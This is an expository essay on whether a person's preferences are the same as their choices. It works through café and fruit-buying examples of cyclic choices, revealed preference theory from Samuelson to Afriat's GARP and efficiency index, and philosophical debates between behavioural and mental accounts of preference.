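# Whether a person's preferences are the same thing as their choices

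## The question and the terms it needs

In economics, decision theory and philosophy, a preference is a relation between options. A person who prefers coffee to tea ranks coffee above tea. Many economists equate preferring a thing with choosing it, so for them a long enough record of someone's choices is a record of her preferences. Others take a preference to be a state of mind that usually, but not always, shows in what a person chooses. The difference matters mainly when a person's choices are not orderly.

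Suppose a woman visits the same café on three mornings and finds only two drinks left each time. On Monday she chooses coffee over tea, on Tuesday tea over orange juice, and on Wednesday juice over coffee. Which drink does she prefer? Her first two choices suggest that she likes coffee most and juice least, but the third contradicts this. Perhaps she ranks the three drinks in a loop. Perhaps coffee is her favourite and she gave in to a passing impulse on Wednesday. Her tastes may have changed overnight, or she may have no settled ranking and make one up each morning.

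Her three purchases are choice data, meaning a record of what a person picked and what else was available at the time. An observer who knows that she bought coffee learns very little without also knowing that she could have had tea. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and this definition deliberately leaves open whether the ranking exists in her head, in the record, or at all. A cycle is a loop of preferences or choices, such as coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee. A whim is a passing impulse that decides a choice.

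Whims can produce a cycle in a customer's choices even when her ranking has none. With three pairs of drinks and two possible picks from each pair, there are eight possible records, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. A customer who picked by tossing a fair coin each morning would therefore produce a cycle one time in four, so a single cycle is weak evidence for any of the explanations above.

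Every discussion of the subject uses two formal conditions, transitivity and completeness. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the choices of the woman in the café accurately reflect her preferences, she violates this condition. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them equally. This is the more demanding condition in ordinary life, and people often don't need to meet it. *Preferences*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of how philosophers use the concept, gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best and so doesn't need to rank the other four.

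The same survey distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking by what it would take to fill them. Sometimes she has not thought about the matter, and reflection would lead her to one answer. Sometimes reflection could lead her to any of several answers, and nothing about her now determines which. And sometimes there may be no answer for her to reach, because she cannot compare the options on a common scale. She may never be able to say, for example, whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. An observer cannot tell from her hesitation alone whether she has a ranking to discover or will have to invent one.

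### Preferences as a graph

The conditions are easier to see in a diagram with a dot, or node, for each option and an arrow from one node to another whenever the person prefers the first option to the second. If we take the café customer's choices to show her preferences, her diagram is a triangle with arrows from coffee to tea, from tea to juice, and from juice back to coffee. When a person's preferences are incomplete, some pairs of nodes have no arrow between them. When every pair has an arrow one way or the other, any failure of transitivity forms a triangular loop like the customer's, because a person who prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C must then prefer C to A.

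Arrows need a fixed meaning, and writers do not always give them one. *turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones*, a technical essay that uses such graphs for preferences over possible worlds, runs them from the preferred to the less preferred, as this report does. *a confusion about preference orderings* distinguishes two meanings that people read into an arrow, that someone prefers one option to the other and that she will only ever move along the arrow. The first can be true without the second for anyone who can plan one step ahead. Suppose the customer likes coffee best, then tea, then juice, and is holding a tea. If a friend at the next table will trade a coffee for a juice, but not for a tea, she does well to swap her tea for a juice first. Someone who saw only that swap would record a choice of juice over tea and get her preference backwards.

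A ranking is a graph that one can straighten out into a list, with every arrow pointing down the page. Loops make that impossible. They also rule out a utility function, which is an assignment of numbers to options such that a preferred option always gets the higher number. Write u for the function. The café customer's choices would require

u(coffee) > u(tea) > u(juice) > u(coffee),

so that the number for coffee would have to exceed itself. In the other direction, any graph with finitely many nodes and no loops does have such numbers. At least one node must have no arrow pointing at it; otherwise one could walk backwards along the arrows for ever, and with finitely many nodes the walk would sooner or later return to a node it had already passed, which is a loop. Give that node the highest number, remove it, and repeat with what remains. The numbers carry only order. Assigning 3, 2 and 1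 to three drinks represents the same ranking as assigning 100, 7 and 0.

This recipe adds rankings when the graph is incomplete. If the customer prefers coffee to both tea and juice but has no view on tea against juice, the recipe still puts one of the two above the other, a ranking she never made. In an exact match, one option has a higher number than another if and only if she prefers it, and two options have equal numbers only if she holds them equal. This is possible only if her preferences are complete as well as free of loops.

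Ties can also make it impossible to assign exact numbers to preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee holds each cup equal to its neighbour, but she prefers the first cup to the last. Her strict preferences form no loop, yet exact numbers still can't represent her preferences, because all the cups would need the same number and the first would need a higher number than the last. Preference theorists therefore extend transitivity to cover ties. They count as a cycle any chain of "at least as good as" that returns to its start and contains at least one strict preference.

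The nodes, or options, in the example are drinks, and economists commonly use bundles of goods in a similar way. But hardly anyone prefers coffee to tea as such. A drinker may prefer drinking coffee while a merchant prefers stocking tea, and whether someone would rather have wood or bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a wall. Philosophers usually take the options to be states of the world instead. The largest such options are world histories, which are complete descriptions of everything that happens from beginning to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes options of that size as general and logically beautiful but cognitively unrealistic, since nobody can deliberate about anything so large.

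Whether there is a loop can depend on how the nodes are chosen. If Monday was cold and Wednesday hot, then "coffee on a cold morning" and "coffee on a hot morning" are different options, the three purchases involve up to six nodes instead of three, and the triangle becomes separate arrows. That may be the right description of her, but it is a suspiciously easy way to remove the loop, because a determined observer can find some difference between any two mornings.

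### The exchange of 2009

These ideas came together in a forum discussion of a short essay, posted on 24 September 2009, about whether the value of human lives grows in proportion to their number. One commenter described expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes) as the right thing to maximise almost by definition. Another disagreed, writing that the preferences of any actual human seem to form a directed graph that is incomplete and can contain cycles. The graph would have to be altered to produce a utility function, and the commenter said it was not obvious that there is a single proper way to do that.

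The opposing side first objected to using isolated situations as the nodes, arguing that real preferences should order whole histories or entire strategies for acting in the world. The sceptic accepted histories as the nodes but saw no reason why the loops should disappear. The opponent then argued that the sceptic believed in cyclic preferences over histories only because he or she equated preference with choice, which is prone to whim. The sceptic replied that "whims are all we can observe," and that the open question is whether anyone can turn them into something coherent in a way that is not arbitrary.

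In the better half of the argument, the opponent replied that a person is a system that would react in definite ways to a vast number of situations, most of which never arise. Asking her questions in plain English samples only a few of those reactions, and does it badly. The real options are too big for her to take in, so every question simplifies them and loses precision, and she can also make a mistake in answering. One should therefore expect incoherent answers even if the thing being studied is coherent, and it makes no sense, the opponent wrote, "to define signal as signal with noise". Questions about preference are meant to find the correct answer, which may differ from the one she gives.

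The sceptical side asked how one could tell signal from noise in people's choices, even in principle, and whether there is also an ideal market price that real trading distorts. The comparison is a good one, because most people would say that a share's price is whatever buyers pay for it, with no truer price behind the trades. If preferences are like that, then calling some choices noise assumes a signal that doesn't exist. The opponent declined to discuss prices and admitted to having no method for telling signal from noise, but replied that people, unlike prices, can recognise their own errors. Someone who sees that she has answered wrongly does not want others to treat her answer as correct by definition.

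Neither side settled the question. The point about error shows that people at least sometimes distinguish what they chose from what they wanted, and any account of preference has to explain this. It does not show that they can always be distinguished, or that what people want would form a ranking without loops. The claim that "whims are all we can observe" is overstated, since someone who takes coffee over tea on every one of two hundred mornings is not displaying two hundred whims in any ordinary sense of the word.

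The diagnosis may also have been wrong. When it was suggested earlier in the thread that a utility function could reproduce a person's behaviour, the sceptical side objected that the aim was to represent the structure of the person's preferences, not to reproduce behaviour. Someone who thinks preferences are just choices would have little reason to draw that distinction.

### Evidence and identity

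Three claims about choices and preferences are easy to confuse. The weakest, which almost nobody denies, is that choices are evidence of preferences. The woman's choice of coffee on Monday is some reason to think she ranks coffee above tea. It is a better reason if she chooses coffee every week, and a worse one if the tea was hidden at the back of the shelf.

A stronger claim is that choices are the only evidence of preferences. This rules out as evidence what people say about themselves, what they appear to enjoy, and what they notice through introspection. The claim is open to doubt, and even if it is true, it does not settle what a preference is. Palaeontologists know trilobites only from fossils, but they do not conclude that trilobites were stones. Similarly, someone can accept that choices are the only evidence of preferences and still hold that preferences are in the mind. "Whims are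 all we can observe" is also a claim about evidence.

The strongest claim is that preferences are the same thing as choices. *How Not to be Stupid*, an essay that appeared on the same forum some months before the exchange, makes this claim almost in passing. It says that a person who prefers A to B will choose A when given both, and that this is what preferring means. The claim that choices are the only evidence of preferences does not imply this one without a further premise, roughly that there is no more to a thing than what an observer can detect. Few people who move from one claim to the other defend that premise. The implication also fails in the other direction. If preferences are just patterns in choices, a customer's remark that she always goes for coffee is still evidence of her preferences, because it is evidence of how she chooses.

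The claims lead to different conclusions about the café. If choices are evidence of preferences, Wednesday's juice is one observation among others and may have been a slip or an impulse. But if her preferences are the same thing as her choices, the juice can't misrepresent them, so either her preferences are cyclic or they changed during the week.

Four views of what preference is have developed around these differences. On the behavioural view, preferences are just patterns in choices. On the mental view, they are states of mind that, together with beliefs, cause choices. A third view identifies a person's preferences with what she would choose if she made no errors, by some stated standard of error. The fourth is the suspicion that people have no single coherent ranking to find. *Secrets of the eliminati* illustrates it with someone who would run from a burning building but will not pay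 to have their body frozen at death in the hope of later revival. The first choice "reveals" a fear of death, and the second "reveals" its absence.

Three questions divide these views. The first is whether people's choices really form cycles, or whether wavering alone would produce most of the apparent cycles in the data. The second is whether anyone can separate whims from preferences without assuming what the preferences are. The third is whether preferences over whole world histories can be cyclic, or whether cycles arise only when people compare parts of histories.

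## The view that preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices

On the behavioural view, the café customer's preference is nothing more than what she chose, or would choose, from the drinks on offer. Defenders of this view seldom deny that people have thoughts and cravings. They claim that a science of choice doesn't need to refer to them, and a good deal of mathematics supports this claim.

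### From Samuelson to Afriat

In the 1930s, economists explained what people buy by saying that buyers maximise utility, which nobody knew how to measure. The American economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1938 that economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, and that without the psychology, explanations based on it were circular. Economists would say that a woman buys bread because it has more utility for her, but their evidence that it has more utility would be that she buys it. Samuelson wanted to drop utility and derive everything the theory said about demand from conditions on observable choices alone. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, a critique of the behavioural view, traces the project to the worry that an unmeasurable quantity was a shaky foundation for economics.

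Economists now call Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a different one, she must never buy the second bundle when she can afford the first. The axiom involves only prices, quantities and purchases.

The weak axiom also compares purchases only two at a time, so it misses longer cycles. Suppose the café never runs out of anything, but prices change daily and the customer always has 2 to spend. On Monday coffee costs 2, tea 1 and juice 3, and she buys coffee. On Tuesday tea costs 2, juice 1 and coffee 3, and she buys tea. On Wednesday juice costs 2, coffee 1 and tea 3, and she buys juice. She could have afforded tea when she bought coffee, but she could not afford coffee when she bought tea. The same is true of tea and juice, and of juice and coffee, so her choices satisfy the weak axiom even though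 they form a cycle.

Hendrik Houthakker, a Dutch-born economist, closed this gap in 1950 with a stronger axiom that forbids loops of any length. He showed that a shopper who satisfies it buys exactly what someone maximising a utility function would buy. The programme had set out to abolish utility but, as Beck observes, it ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choice data.

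Samuelson's Nobel lecture compares the economist with a physicist who says that Galileo's ball rolls down an inclined plane as if to minimise a certain integral. The description helps the physicist predict the ball's motion, though nobody thinks the ball is trying to minimise anything. On this reading, a utility function similarly summarises what a shopper buys without describing the shopper's psychology.

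Houthakker's result requires a record of what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income, and no one has such a record. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found a version that works with a finite list of purchases. It uses a condition that economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it as follows. A purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over any other bundle that would have cost the same or less, and a strict preference if the other bundle would have cost less. GARP forbids any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, it allows a shopper to have several equally good bundles within one budget.

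Suppose that a shopper buys only apples and pears. When apples cost 2 and pears 1, she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. When apples cost 1 and pears 2, she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the usual notation, she buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). The costs are:

| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

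Each time, she buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive and spends 10, when the other bundle would have cost 8. On the first occasion, she could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on an extra apple. If she likes having more fruit, (4, 2) must have more utility for her than (2, 4). By the same reasoning, her second purchase requires (2, 4) to have more utility than (4, 2). She has violated both the weak axiom and GARP, and no utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits her choices.

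Any shopper who maximises such a function satisfies GARP, because a violation would mean that some bundle had more utility than itself. Afriat proved the much less obvious converse. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that rises with the quantity of every good and ranks each purchase as the best the shopper could afford.

The proof shows how to build one. Number the purchases, and write pₜ for the prices and xₜ for the bundle at purchase t. The product pₜ·x is then what a bundle x would have cost at those prices. GARP guarantees that one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

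uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to her at the time. A computer can find these numbers quickly by linear programming. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases. A bundle she could have afforded at purchase t cost no more than xₜ, so its utility is at most uₜ. The inequalities ensure that xₜ itself has utility uₜ, so nothing within her budget was better than what she bought.

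The method works if the fruit shopper swaps her two purchases, so that she buys more of the cheaper fruit each time. She now spends 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 10, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities. For a apples and b pears, utility is then the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8. At prices (2, 1) and with 8 to spend, the first of these can't exceed 0, so her utility can't either, and the bundle she buys gives her 0.

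Afriat's theorem assumes, without evidence from the purchases, that close to any bundle there is another that the shopper would like better. Without this assumption, she could be equally happy with everything, and a utility function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any record. With it, the utility function can always be continuous and concave, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps and never curves upwards. No finite list of purchases of this kind could therefore show that a shopper's preferences lack either property.

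Defenders of the behavioural view may say that if two utility functions imply the same choices in every situation a shopper could face, there is no real difference between them. Someone who thinks the shopper has a ranking in her head will reply that her purchases alone can't reveal which function is hers. Afriat's theorem is compatible with both positions, so economists can use it without choosing between them. In a passage that Beck quotes, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the usual practice, which is to estimate a utility function from the menus for which there are data and then use it to infer what the person would choose from other menus.

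### Degrees of inconsistency

GARP tests only whether a shopper's choices contradict each other. This is too coarse for most purposes because it groups someone who wasted a penny with someone who wasted half her income. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed what economists call Afriat's efficiency index, which measures how far a shopper's choices are from satisfying GARP.

The index weakens the test by a factor e between 0 and 1. A purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over another only if the other bundle would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent, and a strict preference only if it would have cost less than that. When e is 1, this is ordinary GARP. As e falls, purchases reveal fewer preferences, and eventually no loops remain. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the record has no loops.

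The fruit shopper spent 10 each time, and the bundle she didn't buy would have cost 8. Each purchase reveals a strict preference as long as 10e is greater than 8, so her choices form a loop whenever e is above 0.8. At 0.8 both strict preferences disappear, so her index is 0.8. We can describe her as a utility maximiser who wastes up to a fifth of her budget. The café customer with changing prices scores 0.5, because each day she could have bought a different drink for half of what she spent.

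Breaking one link is enough to break a loop, so an index of 0.8 does not mean that every part of the loop involved that much waste. If the bundle the fruit shopper turned down on the second occasion had cost 9.9 instead of 8, her index would be 0.99, even though her first purchase would be unchanged. The index also gives one number for the whole record and doesn't identify the purchases responsible for it.

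"Waste" is an awkward word for a behaviourist because it suggests that the shopper was trying to get something and failed. On the behavioural view, there was nothing for her to fail to get. A strict behaviourist can still use the number to measure the distance between her record and the nearest consistent pattern, but must not say that she made a mistake.

A score of 1 may also mean very little. If the fruit shopper had divided her budget at random on each occasion, with every split equally likely, she would have violated GARP only one time in nine. To violate it, she would have to spend more than two thirds of her budget on apples when apples were expensive and more than two thirds on pears when pears were expensive, and each of these has a one in three chance of happening.

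The test becomes even weaker with more goods. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two budgets and two goods in which 40/49 (about 82 per cent) of all possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises the share to about 95 per cent. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and do not become extreme. This is because any violation needs at least one purchase that concentrates spending on a particular group of goods, and when there are hundreds of goods, nearly all ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly across them.

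A person who filled her trolley at random in a large supermarket would probably satisfy GARP over a handful of visits. If preferences are patterns in choices, her consistent choices mean that she seems to have preferences as much as anyone does. The natural reply is that the pattern includes what she would choose on occasions that never arise, and that over enough of those she would contradict herself. This seems right to me only with the qualification, which a behaviourist must accept, that the view can no longer rest on the record of actual purchases.

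### Economics without psychology

The most combative statement of the view is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They were answering colleagues who wanted economics to draw on brain scans and psychological experiments. They argued that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so discoveries about the brain cannot refute them. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) quotes their remark that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach, and objects that this misdescribes what economists do.

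Suppose a scan showed that the café customer's brain responds more favourably to tea than to coffee, but she keeps buying coffee. On Gul and Pesendorfer's approach, an economist predicting what she will do when the price of coffee rises has no reason to revise the claim that she prefers coffee. The economist might use the scan to develop a new model of her behaviour, but could test it only against her later choices.

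This view is a claim about a technical term. As Beck points out, an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. The claim's narrow scope makes it easier to defend but limits what follows from it. If "preference" in economics is just a name for a pattern in choices, the economist has not shown that the customer lacks a preference in the waiter's sense, or that her choice of juice on Wednesday expressed one.

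The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) offers a more conciliatory defence in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, based on the variety of ways in which people choose rather than on a general suspicion of the mind. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation. Psychologists disagree about the details but agree that how people choose varies with the circumstances. A theory that leaves the mental process unspecified can cover all of these cases, as long as the resulting choices are consistent. Researchers have even applied such a theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a good deal from ours.

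### Coffee, tea and an important meeting

Thoma's other argument challenges what looks like the strongest case for the mental view. Most philosophers think that decision theory refines the ordinary practice of explaining people's actions by what they want and believe, so preferences would have to be states of mind. Thoma replies that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be the ones people ordinarily cite.

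In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this. She likes the taste of coffee better, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. If he tries to model her choices in decision theory with only two options, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", he gets a contradiction. He can't resolve it by calling her indifferent, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if he had mislaid her drink and she had to look for it.

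He therefore has to describe the options in more detail, for example as "drinks tea on the day of an important meeting". To cover other mornings, he may also need to mention how much milk is left, whether she is late, and whether she hopes to impress a tea drinker who is present. The preferences in his model will rank these long descriptions, but her everyday desires are for much simpler things, such as tasting coffee or staying calm.

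Thoma doubts that people form attitudes to the long descriptions. On an ordinary morning, half awake, she thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She has never considered "coffee on a day without a meeting, when I am not late and there is milk left" and ranked it above the corresponding tea. Several psychological theories of choice also involve no such overall judgement. In one, a person's attention shifts at random between features of the options, and she decides when the running total passes a threshold. If preferences must be detailed states of mind, decision theory doesn't apply to someone who chooses like this. It does apply if preferences are patterns in choices, because her choices are consistent once the options are described finely enough.

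Thoma also denies that the mental view explains more. If a child says she swapped one trading card for another because she preferred it, she has told us almost nothing. A more useful explanation would say what she liked about the card, perhaps that it completed a set. According to Thoma, such explanations come from simple, general desires, which we can infer from a pattern of choices just as well as from a pattern of detailed mental preferences. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, adds that fitting a choice into a wider pattern is itself a way of explaining it. This is relevant to the objection that a preference can't cause a choice if the two are the same thing.

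Describing the options more finely brings back a difficulty from the café example, where an observer could remove any loop by finding some difference between the mornings. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the description of the options must respect what the person believes about them. She includes a feature only if, in some situations, the person would choose differently depending on whether they believed it was present. Warm weather would therefore belong in the description of the café customer's options only if it regularly affected what she ordered, and three mornings are far too few to show that. If she chose differently on two mornings that seemed the same to her in every respect, her choices would still be inconsistent under this rule.

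Beck's answer to Thoma relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can say that the customer's preference is whatever in her plays a certain part in producing her choices, without specifying how it works. In this form, the mental view is as general as Thoma claims the behavioural one is. It too requires no particular psychological theory and can cover habits and impulses.

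The same approach works for the long descriptions. Something in Thoma leads her to make coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, and Beck proposes to call that whole mechanism her preference. Thoma needn't be aware of all of it, and the part that responds to meetings can be inactive on a day without one. Her preference is then as specific as decision theory requires, although she has never had a long description in mind.

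Thoma anticipated this reply and thought it added nothing, since we would still be saying only that she chose coffee because she preferred coffee. Beck grants that this is a thin explanation of a single cup. He thinks preferences become useful explanations when they cover large sets of choices, because they then rule out many ways a person might work. If we observed Thoma only on days without meetings, a utility function that always places coffee above tea would fit every observation. It would summarize the record adequately but would be false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it leaves no room for the mechanism that switches her to tea when she has meetings.

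The example works against anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices, but it is less effective against Thoma, whose definition includes what a person would choose. The person in the example would choose tea before a meeting, so the function that always favours coffee is false on Thoma's account too, whether or not anyone ever sees her on such a day. Beck and Thoma still disagree about whether something in her must make it true that she would choose tea, or whether it can simply be true. Beck's position seems more natural, since people do not usually acquire stable dispositions without some internal basis. But an economist who only wants to predict tea sales can leave the question open, and Thoma's case for doing so still holds.

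### Choices that contradict one another

Neither argument helps with someone whose choices remain inconsistent however finely one describes the options. A behaviourist could say that this person has contradictory preferences or none. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel instead kept only the comparisons on which her choices never conflict. Their relation ranks x above y only if she never chooses y when x is available. They proposed it as a guide to which changes make a person better off and did not claim that it describes anything in her mind.

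Bernheim and Rangel's relation has no cycles if the person chooses something from every menu and there is a choice to consult for every finite menu that could be made from the options. Without the second condition, the relation can have a cycle. On the three mornings when the café had only two drinks left, she never chose tea when coffee was available, juice when tea was available, or coffee when juice was available. Based on those choices alone, the relation would have a cycle.

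Now suppose that on Thursday the café has all three drinks. Whichever one she takes, her choice breaks the loop. If she takes coffee, she has chosen it when juice was available, so juice no longer ranks above coffee. If she takes tea, coffee no longer ranks above tea, and if she takes juice, tea no longer ranks above juice.

The general proof is the same. Suppose that some options formed a loop, each ranking above the next and the last above the first, and that all of them were on one menu. Every option would then have another available option ranking above it. By definition, she never chooses an option when one that ranks above it is available, so she could choose nothing from this menu. This contradicts the first condition, which requires her to choose one.

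This proof is about how the relation is built, and it would hold for a person however chaotic her choices were. It gives no reason to think that her preferences, if she has any apart from her choices, are not circular. Her choices between pairs of drinks are still circular after Thursday. The second condition also requires far more than any real record contains, so in practice an observer has to guess what she would choose from menus she has never seen.

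If she takes coffee on Thursday, the relation ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice but leaves coffee and juice unranked. It therefore fails transitivity, even though it has no cycle. An observer cannot treat coffee and juice as tied, because ranking coffee above tea, tea above juice, and juice level with coffee would again create a cycle. Thursday's choice also determines which drink comes first, even if she made it on a whim. Had she taken tea, the remaining chain would have run from tea to juice to coffee, and had she taken juice, it would have run from juice to coffee to tea.

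Observing more choices can only remove rankings. The fruit shopper chose each of her two bundles when she could have had the other, so the relation does not rank them. If a customer chooses coffee over tea on 199 mornings and tea on the two hundredth, the relation does not rank those either, just as if she had chosen each half the time. Bernheim and Rangel apply the test across different ways of presenting the same options, so if a customer orders whatever is listed first on the menu, the relation may rank almost nothing.

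They do allow an observer to set aside choices that rest on a mistake, which would restore some of the lost rankings. If the customer took tea on the two hundredth morning because someone had mislabelled the pots, we learn little from that choice about how she ranks the two drinks. But to know that she made a mistake, the observer has to know that she believed she was pouring coffee, and a record of what she chose and what else was available does not include her beliefs.

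## The view that preference is a ranking in the mind that lies behind choices

The mislabelled pot is not a problem for the mental view. The customer preferred coffee and believed that the pot contained coffee, and these two states caused her to pour from it. Her belief was false, but her preference was the same as on any other morning. Most philosophers think decision theory refines this everyday kind of explanation, and Dietrich and List (2016) agree in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. In their example, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. An economist would represent his wants with a utility function and his beliefs with probabilities, but would explain his trip in the same way.

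### Total subjective comparative evaluations

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences, as economists use the term, are mental states that he calls total subjective comparative evaluations. He reaches this view by asking what preferences would have to be like for economists' assumptions about them to hold even roughly. Besides completeness and transitivity, he identifies three assumptions that economists rarely state. The first is that a person's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. The second is that her preferences stay much the same during the period the economist is studying. The third is that her preferences determine her choices, so she never takes one option while preferring another that she knows she could have.

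Hausman uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences what someone chooses, no matter how she formed it or how foolish it is. "Comparative" distinguishes preferences from wants. A person can want both coffee and tea, but to prefer one she must rank it above the other. "Subjective" means that she ranks the options as she understands them. If she hears that the café has switched to cheaper beans, she may now rank coffee below tea, even if the rumour is false.

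The word "total" has the largest consequences. Suppose Jill could spend Saturday at the cinema or with her uncle. She ranks the cinema higher for her own enjoyment and the visit higher for her uncle's benefit. Both are partial rankings. Her total ranking takes account of everything she considers relevant. Hausman infers that preferences must be total from the assumption that they determine choices. If guilt could make Jill visit her uncle without affecting her preferences, an economist who knew her preferences and beliefs could still predict the wrong choice. So anything that influences her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, must do so through her preferences.

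Hausman's use of "prefer" differs from the ordinary one. If Jill visits her uncle out of duty, she might well say she would have preferred the cinema, but in Hausman's sense she preferred the visit. He accepts that economists have changed the word's meaning and thinks they are entitled to, provided they say so and use the new meaning consistently.

Erik Angner, a philosopher of economics, objected that this account commits economists to an implausible story in which people weigh every consideration and arrive at a grand total. Hausman replied that nobody does this. A complete and transitive ranking that covered everything relevant would be an extraordinary intellectual achievement, especially since, on his view, it would have to rank complete states of the world. Economists who attribute such a ranking to people are idealising, which does little harm when someone is choosing from a shortlist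 of cars she knows well. Her ranking can be total and still be hasty, because a total ranking only has to take in everything that affects her choice.

### From economic theory to the mind

Hausman describes what preferences are if economists are talking about the mind. Dietrich and List argue that economists should take themselves to be doing so, even if they care about nothing except predicting choices. Their argument has three premises:

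1. The best economic theories of decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept as real whatever their best theory requires, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. For Dietrich and List, a theory "requires" whatever exists in every possible world where the theory, on its intended reading, is true. The standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson in this sense long before anyone detected one.

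An economist might agree that something real corresponds to the utility function but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List answer, as Beck does, by pointing to causal roles. Beliefs represent the world to a person and preferences motivate her to act, so anything that plays these roles is presumably a state of mind, whether or not a neuroscientist could identify it. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can say that it wants to eat and believes there is food there. The same explanation would lead us to expect the cat in the living room if the smell of food came from there, whereas someone tracing its nerve signals would have to start again. Dietrich and List therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics does not reduce to brain science. But they think the two economists confused the brain with the mind, and so treated a case for ignoring the brain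 as a case for ignoring the mind.

Behaviourists can object to the premise about normal science. Samuelson's integral appears in every version of the physicist's description of Galileo's ball, but no one looks for it inside the ball. So something can appear in a successful theory without being a part of the world that causes anything. Dietrich and List need the further claim that preferences motivate people, which a strict behaviourist refuses to read into the utility function. Economists also have a separate reason for doubt, because they know that few people's rankings are complete and transitive. Dietrich and List compare this to a physicist's simplified model of a planet, which still refers to a real planet. The comparison is fair, but it supports only the existence of something that economists roughly describe as a ranking, and that something may be much messier.

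Defenders of this view have a more persuasive argument, based on an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A man who takes the largest apple at home goes to a dinner party. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since he passed over the small apple for the medium one and then did the reverse. He is presumably being polite, but an observer who sees only his choices can't tell whether he dislikes taking the largest apple on the plate, is following a rule he doesn't care about, or wants his host to think well of him.

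Dietrich and List hold that these explanations really differ, even if they fit the same choices at the table. The guest could tell us which explanation is right, and the two may lead to different predictions elsewhere. For example, a guest who cares only about his host's opinion might take the large apple when the host leaves the room. Dietrich and List concede that when someone's choices fit exactly one ranking, the dispute with the behaviourist is mainly metaphysical.

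The philosopher Christopher Clarke objects, in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, that a hypothesis about a state defined by its role amounts to a hypothesis about which outputs follow which inputs. A behaviourist can accept a hypothesis of that kind. The objection works well if the inputs are menus and the outputs are choices, but less well for the dinner guest, because the explanations of his choice differ partly in what he would say and how he would feel. A behaviourist who counts those as outputs is relying on much more than choice data.

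### A spoonful of wasabi

Most philosophers who reject the behavioural view begin by arguing that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that he prefers eating wasabi will wrongly expect him to do it again. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. They have the same options and make the same choice, but their preferences are opposite.

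Thoma replies that beliefs belong only in the description of the options. Sam chose to eat what he took to be avocado cream. Tony chose from a list that did not include Vesuvio, because he thought he could not eat there. Once an economist describes the options as the person saw them, preferences can still be patterns in choices. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, since the economist has to attribute beliefs but need not say anything about motives. On this view, Vincent and Tony made different choices, which is awkward because nobody watching them walk in could have told the difference.

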